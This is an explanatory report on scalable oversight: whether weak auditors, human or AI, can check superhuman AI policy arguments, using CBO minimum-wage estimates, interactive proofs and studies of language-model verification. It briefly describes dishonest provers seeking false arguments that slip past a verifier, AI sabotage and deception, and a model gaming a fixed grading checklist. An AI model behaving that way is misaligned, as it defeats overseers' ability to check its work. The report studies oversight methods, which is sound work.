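# Whether Weak Verifiers Can Audit Superhuman Policy Arguments

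## Policy arguments, auditors and what an audit must show

A policy argument is a chain of reasoning that uses data, estimates of cause and effect, and a model to predict what a policy will do, often ending with a recommendation. Finance ministries, central banks and parliamentary budget offices routinely produce such arguments, and others with similar training can usually check them. An AI system that surpassed those experts could produce policy arguments that no person could have written or could redo. Whether people could still tell the sound ones from the unsound ones is a special case of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

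Much of the vocabulary comes from theoretical computer science, where an interactive proof is an exchange of messages between a prover and a verifier. The prover, the stronger party, makes a claim and argues for it. It may have any amount of computing power, and nobody assumes that it is honest. The verifier is honest but has limited computing power, and it decides whether to accept a claim it could not have produced. In this report, the prover is an AI system. The verifier, or auditor, might be a legislator's staff, a national audit office, or a smaller AI model that such people have reason to trust.

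A good checking procedure needs both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim can get it accepted. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an office could be perfectly complete by approving every analysis or perfectly sound by rejecting every one. The hard part is making soundness hold against every possible prover. Ordinary peer review catches the mistakes of people who are mostly trying to get things right, but a sound procedure must also work against a prover that searches for a false argument this particular verifier will miss.

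An auditor can accept an analysis by reproducing it, by checking it without reproducing it, or by trusting its source. To reproduce it, the auditor repeats the analysis from the same data. Checking takes less work, as when a proof-checking program confirms every line of a mathematical proof it could never have found. Trust rests on the producer's record, incentives and credentials, and most legislators and nearly all voters accept government economics this way. If the producer is more capable than any available auditor, reproduction is impossible by definition. Trust remains possible, but a record is good evidence only if someone was able to check the earlier claims in it, so auditors must rely mostly on checking.

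### A 15-dollar minimum wage

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress impartial economic and budget estimates. Its *Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage* (2019) is a representative example of a careful policy argument made by people. The federal minimum was $7.25 an hour, and the largest of the three options that CBO examined would have raised it to $15 in six annual steps, ending in January 2025. CBO's median estimate was that 1.3 million workers who would otherwise have had jobs would be jobless in an average week of 2025, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million. CBO also estimated that about 17 million workers would get a raise and that the number of people in poverty would fall by, coincidentally, 1.3 million.

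CBO calculated the job loss by multiplying its estimates of how many workers the law would affect, how large a raise the law would force, and how strongly employment responds to a forced raise. Economists express that last quantity as an elasticity. At an elasticity of −0.25, a 10 percent raise cuts the employment of the affected workers by 2.5 percent. CBO then adjusted the product for indirect effects in the wider economy.

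A reader can approximate CBO's headline estimate of job losses with a pocket calculator. CBO expected the option to affect 17 million workers directly, 2.9 million of them teenagers, with an average required raise of 21 percent. Its elasticities were about −0.83 for affected teenagers and −0.27 for affected adults. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 0.5 million lost jobs among teenagers and 0.8 million among adults, or 1.3 million in total. Part of this agreement is luck, since the calculation gives both groups the same average raise and ignores the wider economy, and CBO's own split was 0.6 and 0.7 million. The calculation still checks the estimate without reproducing CBO's analysis. It takes a minute and would catch a misplaced decimal point, but it gives no reason to believe that −0.27 is the right elasticity.

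Reproducing the whole analysis would take much longer, and outsiders cannot always do it even when the authors are human and cooperative. CBO's interactive tool, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, lets users vary the policy, and CBO has posted the code for its 2019 elasticities beside it. But the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a higher minimum wage, could not work out how much CBO's employment assumptions drove the budget estimates in a 2021 analysis, because CBO had not published the information needed for the calculation.

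CBO has revised its minimum-wage estimates twice since 2019. In February 2021 it estimated that a 15-dollar minimum by 2025 would cut employment by 1.4 million and poverty by 0.9 million. In *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), it estimated that raising the minimum to 17 dollars by July 2029 would leave 0.7 million more people jobless and 0.4 million fewer in poverty. The job loss is about half as large despite the higher minimum because wages would have grown in the meantime, so the 17-dollar floor would directly affect only 8.9 million workers. The 2021 and 2023 job figures are also means, whereas the 2019 figure was a median. CBO thought that employment might respond much more strongly than its median assumption but could not respond much less, so the mean loss is higher than the median.

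### The same analysis from a stronger prover

Suppose an AI system analyzes a 15-dollar minimum wage. It estimates thousands of elasticities, one for each combination of occupation, region and type of employer, instead of one for teenagers and one for adults, and each estimate feeds into others. It models several million individual households as their members change their hours, move, retrain or retire. Its projection covers ten years, like the budget estimates in CBO's 2023 report, whereas the 2019 projection stopped at 2025. The system then produces a short statement of jobs lost and people lifted out of poverty, along with a recommendation. No economist could do this work by hand, or keep enough of it in mind to say where it might have gone wrong.

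Governments do not yet seem to rely on anything like that, but they have started to use AI where policy arguments are made. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, an article for the British magazine New Statesman based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, reported that an act of parliament contained text from a large language model. He also reported that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review, which shapes how much Britain spends on housing, schools and hospitals. One supplier told him that his firm's products analyse new policies for education and defence. Officials used to read spending bids themselves and presumably still could. But a government that brings in software to save its officials' time is unlikely to have them redo the software's work, which leaves an auditor in much the same position as if they were unable to redo it.

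### Five layers

A policy argument contains several kinds of claim that fail in different ways, so "Is this analysis right?" is too coarse a question for an auditor. The minimum-wage example has five layers: computation, data, causal estimates, the prediction of behaviour over ten years, and the weighing of gains against losses. For each layer, it matters whether there is a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that somebody could know independently of the argument.

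The inputs and the formula determine the result of a computation, so it is clear what would count as an error. A second computer can check the result by running the same program, though this might take a lot of computing power for the AI system's version.

The data layer has a ground truth too, although CBO did not have direct access to it. CBO took its wages from a government survey of roughly 160,000 workers. Many of them reported no hourly wage, so CBO divided their weekly earnings by their usual hours, after correcting those hours for misreporting. Each of those workers did have an actual wage in 2018, and in most cases an employer's payroll recorded it. An auditor with legal access to the payroll records could draw a few hundred names at random and compare their recorded wages with CBO's figures. The auditor could not easily recover information that nobody collected. For instance, the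 survey does not identify the city or county where people work, so CBO left out local minimum wages.

Causal estimates are harder to check because they depend on something nobody can observe. The effect of a minimum wage on employment is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Economists estimate the latter by comparing places that raised their minimum with places that did not, and they disagree about which places to compare. For workers of all ages, CBO relied chiefly on 11 studies. Their elasticities ranged from 0.4, which would mean that a higher minimum creates jobs, to −1.7, which would mean that a 10 percent raise eliminates 17 percent of the affected jobs. CBO settled on a median of −0.25 but acknowledged how sensitive that number was to the choice of studies. The middle value of the 11 was −0.20, and dropping a single study from the middle of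 the list would have moved it to −0.55. Since the job loss scales roughly with this elasticity, using −0.55 would have more than doubled the headline figure of 1.3 million. EPI argued in *Low-wage workers will see huge gains from minimum wage hike, CBO finds* that 1.3 million was already "much too pessimistic" given the best of the research. Both sides had read the literature, but there was no known correct answer against which to check their estimates.

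Predicting behaviour requires more than the causal layer, because it applies estimates from past increases to a future one. The 15-dollar option would have raised the federal minimum by about 105 percent, a larger increase than any earlier law had required. CBO therefore strengthened its elasticities, reasoning that employers respond more when a raise is larger, covers more workers, lasts, and leaves them time to adjust. That reasoning is sensible, but it is a judgement about conditions nobody had seen. Ground truth for this layer arrives late and is incomplete. Congress did not adopt the option, and in January 2024 CBO still listed the federal minimum at 7.25 dollars, so there was no 2025 outcome to compare with CBO's estimate of 1.3 million. Even if the option had become law, statisticians would have seen 2025 employment only with the higher minimum and would have had to estimate employment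 without it. Only the background forecasts can be checked directly against what happened, such as CBO's projection that low-wage workers' pay would grow by 3.5 percent a year from 2018 to 2025 under current law.

The last layer is weighing the gains against the losses. CBO estimated that the 15-dollar option would raise the real income of families below the poverty line by about 8 billion dollars a year and reduce that of families above it by about 16 billion. It would raise pay for 17 million workers and leave 1.3 million jobless, nearly half of them teenagers. CBO did not say whether this was a good trade, and its report contains no recommendations. An AI system asked which minimum wage to adopt would have to supply the weights that CBO left out, and no survey or experiment measures how many raises make up for one lost job. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have true answers.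 Even if they do, an auditor has no independent source to check them against. Weighing can also enter earlier in the analysis. For example, reporting a median where a mean would show a larger loss already affects how the trade looks.

### Knowing best and being in charge

When CBO and EPI disagree, a voter who cannot judge which states make a good comparison group also cannot judge which institution is better at choosing them, because recognising superior competence takes some of that competence. People rely on proxies such as CBO's mandate to be impartial, or its having sent a draft to three outside economists, two of whom had each co-written one of the 11 studies. If a prover surpassed every economist, the outside reviewers would be in the voter's position too. If two such provers gave opposite advice, nobody could tell which one to defer to without some way of checking them.

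A protocol that let ordinary people confirm an AI system's answers to political questions would support the claim that someone or something knows those answers, but it would not show that the knower should rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which are better, and then asks: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of Estlund, sets out the argument that Estlund opposes: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two claims, but Estlund attacks the third.

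The economist Bryan Caplan finds Estlund's question less damaging than Estlund does. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability*, part of a 2006 exchange on the website Cato Unbound, Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better answer to it than "because there are more of us". He quotes Estlund as holding that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, though not to literally everyone. Caplan suspected that this came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. If Estlund's condition is right, though, it matters a good deal who can carry out the audit. Estlund's opening post, *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, argued that the economists' claim to authority fails if some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best. An audit that only another AI system could follow would leave those citizens with the same grounds for doubt.

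## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

Checking an answer often takes less work or skill than producing one. Some AI researchers think this is true of nearly all tasks and base safety plans on it. Others think its defenders have generalised from the tasks that happen to be easy to check.

### Sudoku, P and NP

A completed Sudoku is easy to check. Each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes must contain the digits 1 to 9 exactly once, and a patient child can confirm that in a few minutes. Filling in the grid usually takes longer, because the solver has to try digits and go back when they lead to contradictions. A computer does either job almost instantly on a 9-by-9 grid. As the grid gets larger, the work of checking grows modestly, but the work of solving grows far faster in the worst case for every known method.

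Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, makes this contrast precise with two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. For example, "Does this grid puzzle have a solution?" belongs to NP, and the filled-in grid is the certificate. Most computer scientists believe NP contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it.

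When checking is this easy, it hardly matters how the answer was produced. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of differential equations courses, which teach solution methods without justifying them because a student can substitute the result into the equation and see whether it holds. Cook concludes that an unreliable generative AI system is likewise acceptable if its users can check its solutions far more easily than they could find them.

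NP is by definition a class of questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. So even if finding answers is harder than checking them within NP, the same may not be true of questions in general, many of which have answers with no known short proof. For example, a completed grid proves that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, but for large puzzles in general, nobody knows a comparably short proof that a puzzle has none. Auditors face a similar problem, since they can point to an error in an analysis but have nothing comparable to show that it contains none.

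For some tasks, producing is easier than checking. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The usual reply is that a verifier can reject any program that comes without an easy proof that it stops, which makes the producer responsible for supplying the proof. This protects soundness but reduces completeness, because the verifier will also reject good programs whose proofs are too hard to follow. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that general limits on computation apply both to finding true statements about what a program does and to checking proposed ones, and they give a precise sense in which finding them is harder.

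Deductive arguments are generally easier to check than to produce. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as a search for a valid sequence of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. The producer has to find the whole sequence, while the checker only has to confirm that each step is valid. An auditor could check a very long policy argument this way if every step were a deduction. But CBO's decision to strengthen its elasticities, for example, was a judgement, and no rule of inference settles whether a judgement was right.

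### Christiano and Wentworth

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that he could never have had, and testing a computer chip is far easier than designing and manufacturing one. If Christiano is right, people could give AI systems difficult work, including making AI safe, and judge the results.

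John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks that people are much worse at judging the work they get from others than they realise. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he claims that if he researched any one of the things in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would usually find defects that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He missed them in the shop because he did not know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. A badly placed screen, for instance, gives him a sore neck hours later, and even then he has to work out the cause.

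Sometimes the buyer cannot find the fault even after a failure. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who build an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, the worker who made one connector cannot tell whether the connector caused the failure, because isolating the fault would itself be a large project.

Several readers thought that these examples missed the point. One replied that he can tell whether a chair is comfortable or a water bottle leaks without being able to make either. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote that the claim is only that checking is easier than producing, so checking can still be hard. On his view, a refrigerator with unnoticed flaws is a counterexample only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, said that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who thinks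 hiring is difficult because it is hard to verify that someone is good at a job. Xu also accused Wentworth of sliding from "some properties are hard to check" to "most important properties are hard to check". Wentworth answered that a single property is enough. If people's survival depends on an AI system not deceiving them, and they cannot check for deception, then being able to check everything else does not help much.

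Christiano did not reply to that post, but in an earlier exchange with Wentworth he had conceded that flaws can be very hard to find. Someone sabotaging software can concentrate on one spot, while the defender has to search everywhere. Christiano argued that people can delegate the search too, to a second AI system, and then only have to confirm the flaw it points out. Wentworth doubted that confirming is reliably easy. He noted that juries are notoriously unreliable, even though jurors hear each lawyer explain what is wrong with the other's case. That is weak evidence, since juries can go wrong for other reasons, such as prejudice or inattention.

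The CBO analysis has an example for each side. The middle elasticity depended heavily on a single study. Thinking to test for this takes some expertise, but once someone suggests it, anyone can confirm it by putting the 11 studies' estimates in order. This is the kind of case Christiano has in mind. CBO's omission of local minimum wages is closer to Wentworth's refrigerator. A legislator who read only the headline figure would have no reason to ask about it and would depend on CBO to disclose it, as CBO did. A second AI system could raise the question if the prover did not. But the legislator would then want to know how much the omission matters, and CBO's survey data are not enough to determine that.

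Shah's distinction is correct, but it makes the claim less useful for auditing a superhuman prover. Suppose an analysis would take a team of economists a thousand years to produce and fifty years to check. Checking it would be twenty times easier than producing it, but still far too slow for any legislature. For an audit to work, the auditor must be able to check the analysis, however much harder it was to produce.

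### Wei's five conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei offers a more specific account of which tasks are easy to check. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check one within seconds, they can check many at once, the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution, and they can rank solutions from better to worse. Applied to the five layers of the minimum-wage analysis, the conditions give roughly these results:

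| Layer | Agreed standard | Quick to check | Many at once | Check tracks quality | Easy to rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes, by size of error |
| Data | Yes, where records exist | No, days or weeks | By sampling | Mostly | Yes, by error rate |
| Causal estimates | No | No | Partly | Weakly | Disputed |
| Ten-year prediction | In part | No, up to ten years | No | Weakly | Only afterwards |
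| Weighing gains and losses | No | No | No | No | Yes, but people's rankings differ |

Wei had training in mind, where a system learns from many graded attempts. Speed and scale matter much less to a national audit office, which can spend weeks examining one analysis before a vote. The office still needs an agreed standard and a check that tracks quality, and the bottom three layers lack one or both.

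Even computation is not always much easier to check than to perform. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and rerunning the AI system's household model could take as long as the first run. He also describes tasks for which checking an answer takes much longer than proposing one. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Ten-year policy predictions also take much longer to check than to make, and they are harder to check because a country cannot both pass a law and not pass it to compare the results.

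Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it easier to check solutions in a mathematics competition, as Wei points out, and a good set of test cases makes it easier to check a program. A government could prepare the data layer by matching survey responses to payroll records once and reusing the result in every later audit. For causal estimates, an auditor could simulate labour markets in which the true effect of a minimum wage is known, and see whether the prover's method recovers it. A method that failed would be suspect, but one that passed might still fail in the real labour market, which may not resemble the simulations.

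Someone also has to decide what to test. Alperen Keles, who writes about verification, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same software. Each test's result may be objective, but the choice of tests reflects what their author thought was important. For example, one auditor might simulate only job losses, while another might also include cuts in hours.

### What researchers have measured in language models

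Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to criticise short summaries of texts. People who saw these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. They also found flaws that human writers had planted in deliberately misleading summaries 50 percent more often. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but on most tasks they were still better than smaller models at criticising their own work.

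Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell that an answer was flawed with its ability to say what the flaw was. They found no clear trend of the gap closing as models grew, which suggested that even large models could detect flaws that they did not describe. This matters to an auditor because a person can check a specific criticism but has to take a bare verdict of "flawed" on trust.

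Those models are now several generations old. Researchers have since measured the gap between producing and checking answers in many settings, usually calling it the "generation-verification gap", and have used it to train models on their own judgements. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that the term covers at least three gaps. A computational gap is between solving a problem, such as a Sudoku, and checking the solution. A factual gap is between recalling a fact and recognising it. An aesthetic gap is between writing well and recognising good writing.

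Davidson and colleagues studied the factual kind by inventing 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and training models from four open families on them. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated material, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. After the researchers replaced an old fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer to an open question, but confirmed both the old and new answers when asked about each. An AI auditor with this weakness might confirm a superseded CBO estimate as readily as the current one.

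The same researchers also tested how well commercial models could produce and check real facts from memory, including basketball scores. For games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time. It accepted a correct score 80 percent of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88 percent of the time. The gap is smaller than it looks, because random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an open one. More reasoning did not close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Smaller models derived from larger ones kept more of the ability to accept true statements than of the ability to reject false ones. This weakens the case for using a small, trusted model as an auditor, since an auditor's main job is to reject false claims.

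Policy arguments also contain a lot of open-ended writing and judgement that has no answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) studied this setting with short stories. In the paper, a model has a generation-verification gap if, for some N, the response it picks as the best of its N attempts has a higher expected quality than a single response. In the experiment, small open models wrote several stories, compared them in pairs and chose the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the chosen stories better than single attempts from N = 2 upwards, and by a wider margin as N grew.

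Both G and V(N) are averages, and a verifier can raise an average without guaranteeing any single answer. Suppose half of all policy analyses are sound, and a verifier matches GPT 5.4's basketball record, accepting 80 percent of the sound ones and 12 percent of the unsound ones. About 87 percent of the analyses it accepts will be sound, up from 50 percent, but a legislator relying on one of them still faces about a 13 percent chance that it is unsound. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) reaches a similar statistical conclusion about groups of people and models that check one another. In its mathematical model, even a small chance that someone reviews each false claim can lower the overall rate of falsehood, but some false claims remain.

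The 87 percent figure also depends on nobody having chosen the unsound analyses for their ability to get past the verifier. Training can select for that ability even when no one intends it. Motwani and colleagues describe a model that learned to write stories that scored well on a fixed checklist. Its scores rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how AI agents learn from feedback, reports that trivial patterns can also earn high marks when individual steps are graded, and that step-by-step grading helps less in tasks such as creative writing than in coding.

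A checklist is harder to exploit if it changes during training. Motwani and colleagues had the judge compare stories in pairs and added a new criterion every hundred training steps, and the model kept improving for more than a thousand steps. Human readers gave the trained model a 70.5 percent win rate over the original, so the original still won a fair share of the comparisons. That matters little for short stories, because a reader can put down a bad one, but a legislature deciding on a minimum wage may have only one analysis to act on.

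## Interactive proofs: checking a prover stronger than oneself

Researchers have measured language models' accuracy as an average over many answers. Interactive proofs offer soundness for each claim, because the verifier asks random questions that the prover cannot predict.

A colour-blind woman can check that two otherwise identical socks differ in colour. She shows them to a friend, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then tells her whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can be right every time. If the colours are the same, the friend can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So if the friend is right in all 20 rounds, the woman can be almost certain that the colours differ without having to trust her friend.

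### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990, lets a verifier check the total of a very long list of numbers without reading the list. It works when a polynomial, a formula built from additions and multiplications, produces every number in the list.

Suppose a labour-market simulation sorts workers into eight groups by their answers to three yes-or-no questions, x1, x2 and x3, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose also that g = x1·x2 + x3 gives the number of jobs lost in each group. The product x1·x2 adds one lost job in two of the groups, and x3 adds one in four of them, so the total is 6. Anyone can add up eight numbers, but 60 questions would produce more than a quintillion groups. A large data centre could add up the losses in under an hour, while a laptop would need decades.

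Both sides calculate in a field of 101 elements, the whole numbers from 0 to 100, which start again at 0 after 100. The prover claims that the total is 6. The verifier asks for the sum over x2 and x3 as a formula in x1, and an honest prover answers 2·x1 + 2. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for x1, gets 2 and 4, and checks that they add up to 6.

That proves little so far, because a dishonest prover could have made up a formula with the right total. So the verifier picks a random number for x1, say 37, and puts it into the prover's formula, which gives 76. No worker answers "37" to a yes-or-no question, but the polynomial has a value there anyway. The prover now has to show that the sum over x2 and x3 is 76 when x1 is 37. Two more rounds deal with x2 and x3 in the same way:

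| Round | Honest prover's formula | Values at 0 and 1 | Required total | Verifier's random number | Next value to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·x1 + 2 | 2 and 4 | 6 | 37 | 76 |
| 2 | 74·x2 + 1 | 1 and 75 | 76 | 5 | 68 |
| 3 | x3 + 84 | 84 and 85 | 68 | 90 | 73 |

In the last round, 84 and 85 add up to 169, which is 68 after subtracting 101. Nothing is left to sum, so the verifier computes g itself at the three random numbers. It gets 37·5 + 90 = 275, which is 73 after subtracting 101 twice, and it accepts the claim.

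Suppose the prover claims that the total is 7. The honest formula would expose the lie, since 2 and 4 do not add up to 7, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 3·x1 + 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula agrees with the honest one for at most one of the 101 possible values of x1, in this case 0. If the verifier picks 37, the false formula gives 12 where the honest one gives 76, and the prover has to defend a false value for a shorter sum. It can lie again in each later round, with at most a 1-in-101 chance of escaping each time. If it never escapes, the verifier's own calculation of g exposes it at the end. A false claim therefore survives with probability at most 3/101, or about 3 percent. Extra computing power does not help the prover, because it must commit to each formula before it learns the verifier's next random number.

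With 60 variables, the verifier needs 60 rounds and still calculates g only once. If the two sides replace 101 with a 30-digit prime, and no variable in the formula is raised to a power above 1, the verifier has less than one chance in 10^27 of accepting a false claim.

The protocol only establishes what g adds up to. If the analyst had wanted to count the groups for which "x1 and x2, or x3" is true, the right answer would be 5, but g adds up to 6 because it counts the group with three yeses twice. A prover that claimed 6 would still pass every test.

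### What IP = PSPACE means

IP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers a prover can establish to a verifier through an interactive proof. The verifier's number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. In 1990 Adi Shamir built on the sum-check protocol to prove that the two classes are the same, or IP = PSPACE.

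PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, many other problems. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A complete winning strategy needs a reply to every possible sequence of moves, so on a large board it would be too long to write down or read. Shamir's theorem means that a prover that had worked out the answer could still convince a verifier with a modest computer.

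The theorem also covers claims with no known short proof, such as the claim that a large Sudoku-like puzzle has no solution. The prover and verifier turn the puzzle's rules into a polynomial that equals 1 for every correct way of filling in the grid and 0 for every incorrect one. The puzzle has no solution exactly when these values sum to 0. An auditor could use the same approach to confirm that no household in a simulation ever spends more money than it has, but not to rule out errors that nobody had thought to define.

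Shamir's theorem puts no limit on how long the prover takes. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol that an honest prover can run with a feasible amount of computing. The verifier's work depends mainly on the size of the input and on how many steps of the computation must run in sequence. The protocol therefore suits a simulation of millions of households over ten years, because a computer can update most of the households in parallel. The verifier would still have to read the household data but would not have to rerun the model.

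### Two servers and one disputed step

Protocols of this kind require someone to rewrite the computation as polynomials. A simpler method works if the verifier can consult two provers and at least one of them is honest. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this method, called refereed delegation, in 2011. The verifier gives both provers the same computation and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, it finds the first step where they differ and carries out that step itself. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which adapts the idea to machine learning, describes these protocols as simpler and significantly more efficient than those for a single untrusted prover.

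Suppose an audit office hires two firms to run the AI system's minimum-wage simulation, which takes a trillion steps. The first firm reports 1.3 million lost jobs and the second reports 0.9 million. Both started from the same program and data, so their runs must have diverged at some step. The office asks each firm for the state of the simulation's memory after half a trillion steps. If the two states match, the office searches the second half of the run, and otherwise the first half. It repeats this question at the midpoint of the remaining range, and after about 40 rounds it finds a single step where the firms agree on the memory before the step but not after it. Perhaps that step multiplies a worker's hourly wage of 9 dollars by 30 hours, and the first firm has 270 while the second has 207. The office does the multiplication itself and rejects the second firm's result.

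The memory of such a simulation would be far too large to send 40 times, so the servers send a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. They can arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash is computed from the two below it. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) applies this method to blockchain records. The verifier starts with the hashes at the top of the two provers' trees, asks each prover for the two below, and follows a branch where they differ until it reaches the first disputed record. The audit office could use the tree to inspect only the wage and the hours in the disputed multiplication. Unlike sum-check, this method assumes that no prover can find two different states with the same hash. Cryptographers believe this about standard hash functions but have not proved it.

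It may also be hard to know that one of the provers is honest. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert et al., 2019) instead assumes that both provers want to maximise their profit. Under its payment scheme, both report the true result and the verifier never has to check anything. The verifier only needs to be able to do a small check, and the work this would take grows with the logarithm of the size of the computation. The scheme would suit two commercial data centres, but it is less clear that it would suit an AI system that cared more about which law passed than about its fee.

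The servers also have to run the same program, down to the random numbers and the rounding. Large simulations often add numbers in whatever order the processors finish, which changes the rounding slightly, so two honest firms could disagree unless the office fixed the order beforehand. If the firms had used different economic models, the search would end at a disputed assumption, which the office could not settle by multiplying numbers. Debate between AI systems narrows disputes in the same way, but applies this to claims that a computer cannot settle.

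### Claims about data that nobody can read in full

Many claims in a policy argument are about a population, such as all American workers, that the verifier can sample but not examine in full. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), by Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff, studies a verifier that receives a prediction rule from an untrusted prover. The verifier must check whether the rule predicts nearly as well as the best rule of its kind, using less data than it would need to learn such a rule itself.

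They proved that, for some kinds of rule, checking can take far fewer samples than learning. Suppose a rule predicts which workers will lose their jobs by using a separate wage cut-off for each of 10,000 combinations of occupation and region. The number of samples needed to learn such a rule grows in proportion to the number of cut-offs, while the number needed to check it grows roughly with the square root. Ignoring constant factors, learning the rule takes 10,000 samples and checking it takes 100. But they also found a kind of rule for which checking takes almost as many samples as learning.

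Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum proved similar results about distributions in *Verifying the Unseen* (2022). Their verifier checks claims such as how many different values occur in a population, or how evenly the population is spread over them. If there are N possible values, estimating these quantities without help takes on the order of N/log N samples, but an untrusted prover's help reduces this to roughly the square root of N. For a million possible values, this means about a thousand samples instead of tens of thousands, again ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors.

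An auditor can learn from so few samples by counting repeats. Suppose an AI system sorts workers into a million cells by occupation, county and wage, and claims that the workers are spread evenly across all the cells. If that is true, an auditor who draws 5,000 workers at random should find about 12 pairs who share a cell. If the workers occupy only half of the cells, there should be about 25 pairs. The auditor can usually tell these cases apart without identifying the empty cells, which would take at least several hundred thousand draws. Real workers are not spread evenly. In that case, a prover can help by stating how common each sampled cell is, and the auditor can test whether those statements fit the pattern of repeats.

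All this depends on samples that the prover did not choose, because a prover that supplied the 5,000 workers could pick them to fit its description. The audit office would have to draw its own names from payroll records, but workers paid in cash might be missing from both those records and the prover's data. Even with better samples, Goldwasser and her co-authors' verifier checks how well a rule predicts only for the population it samples, and a higher minimum wage would change that population.

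### OpenAI's manuscripts and the Lean proof checker

Mathematics is the most favourable case for a weak verifier. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traced all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

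Part of the collection came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Citing OpenAI's repository, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42 percent of the main results, which would be about 156 of the 372. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions formalisations of "many of the proofs" without listing them, and promises more. The ten results that OpenAI had published earlier, on 1 August, all had Lean proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned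 about the majority that lack a Lean proof.

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Unlike the verifier in sum-check, which asks random questions, the kernel reads the entire proof. A person who relies on the kernel can skip the proof and read only the theorem and the definitions it uses.

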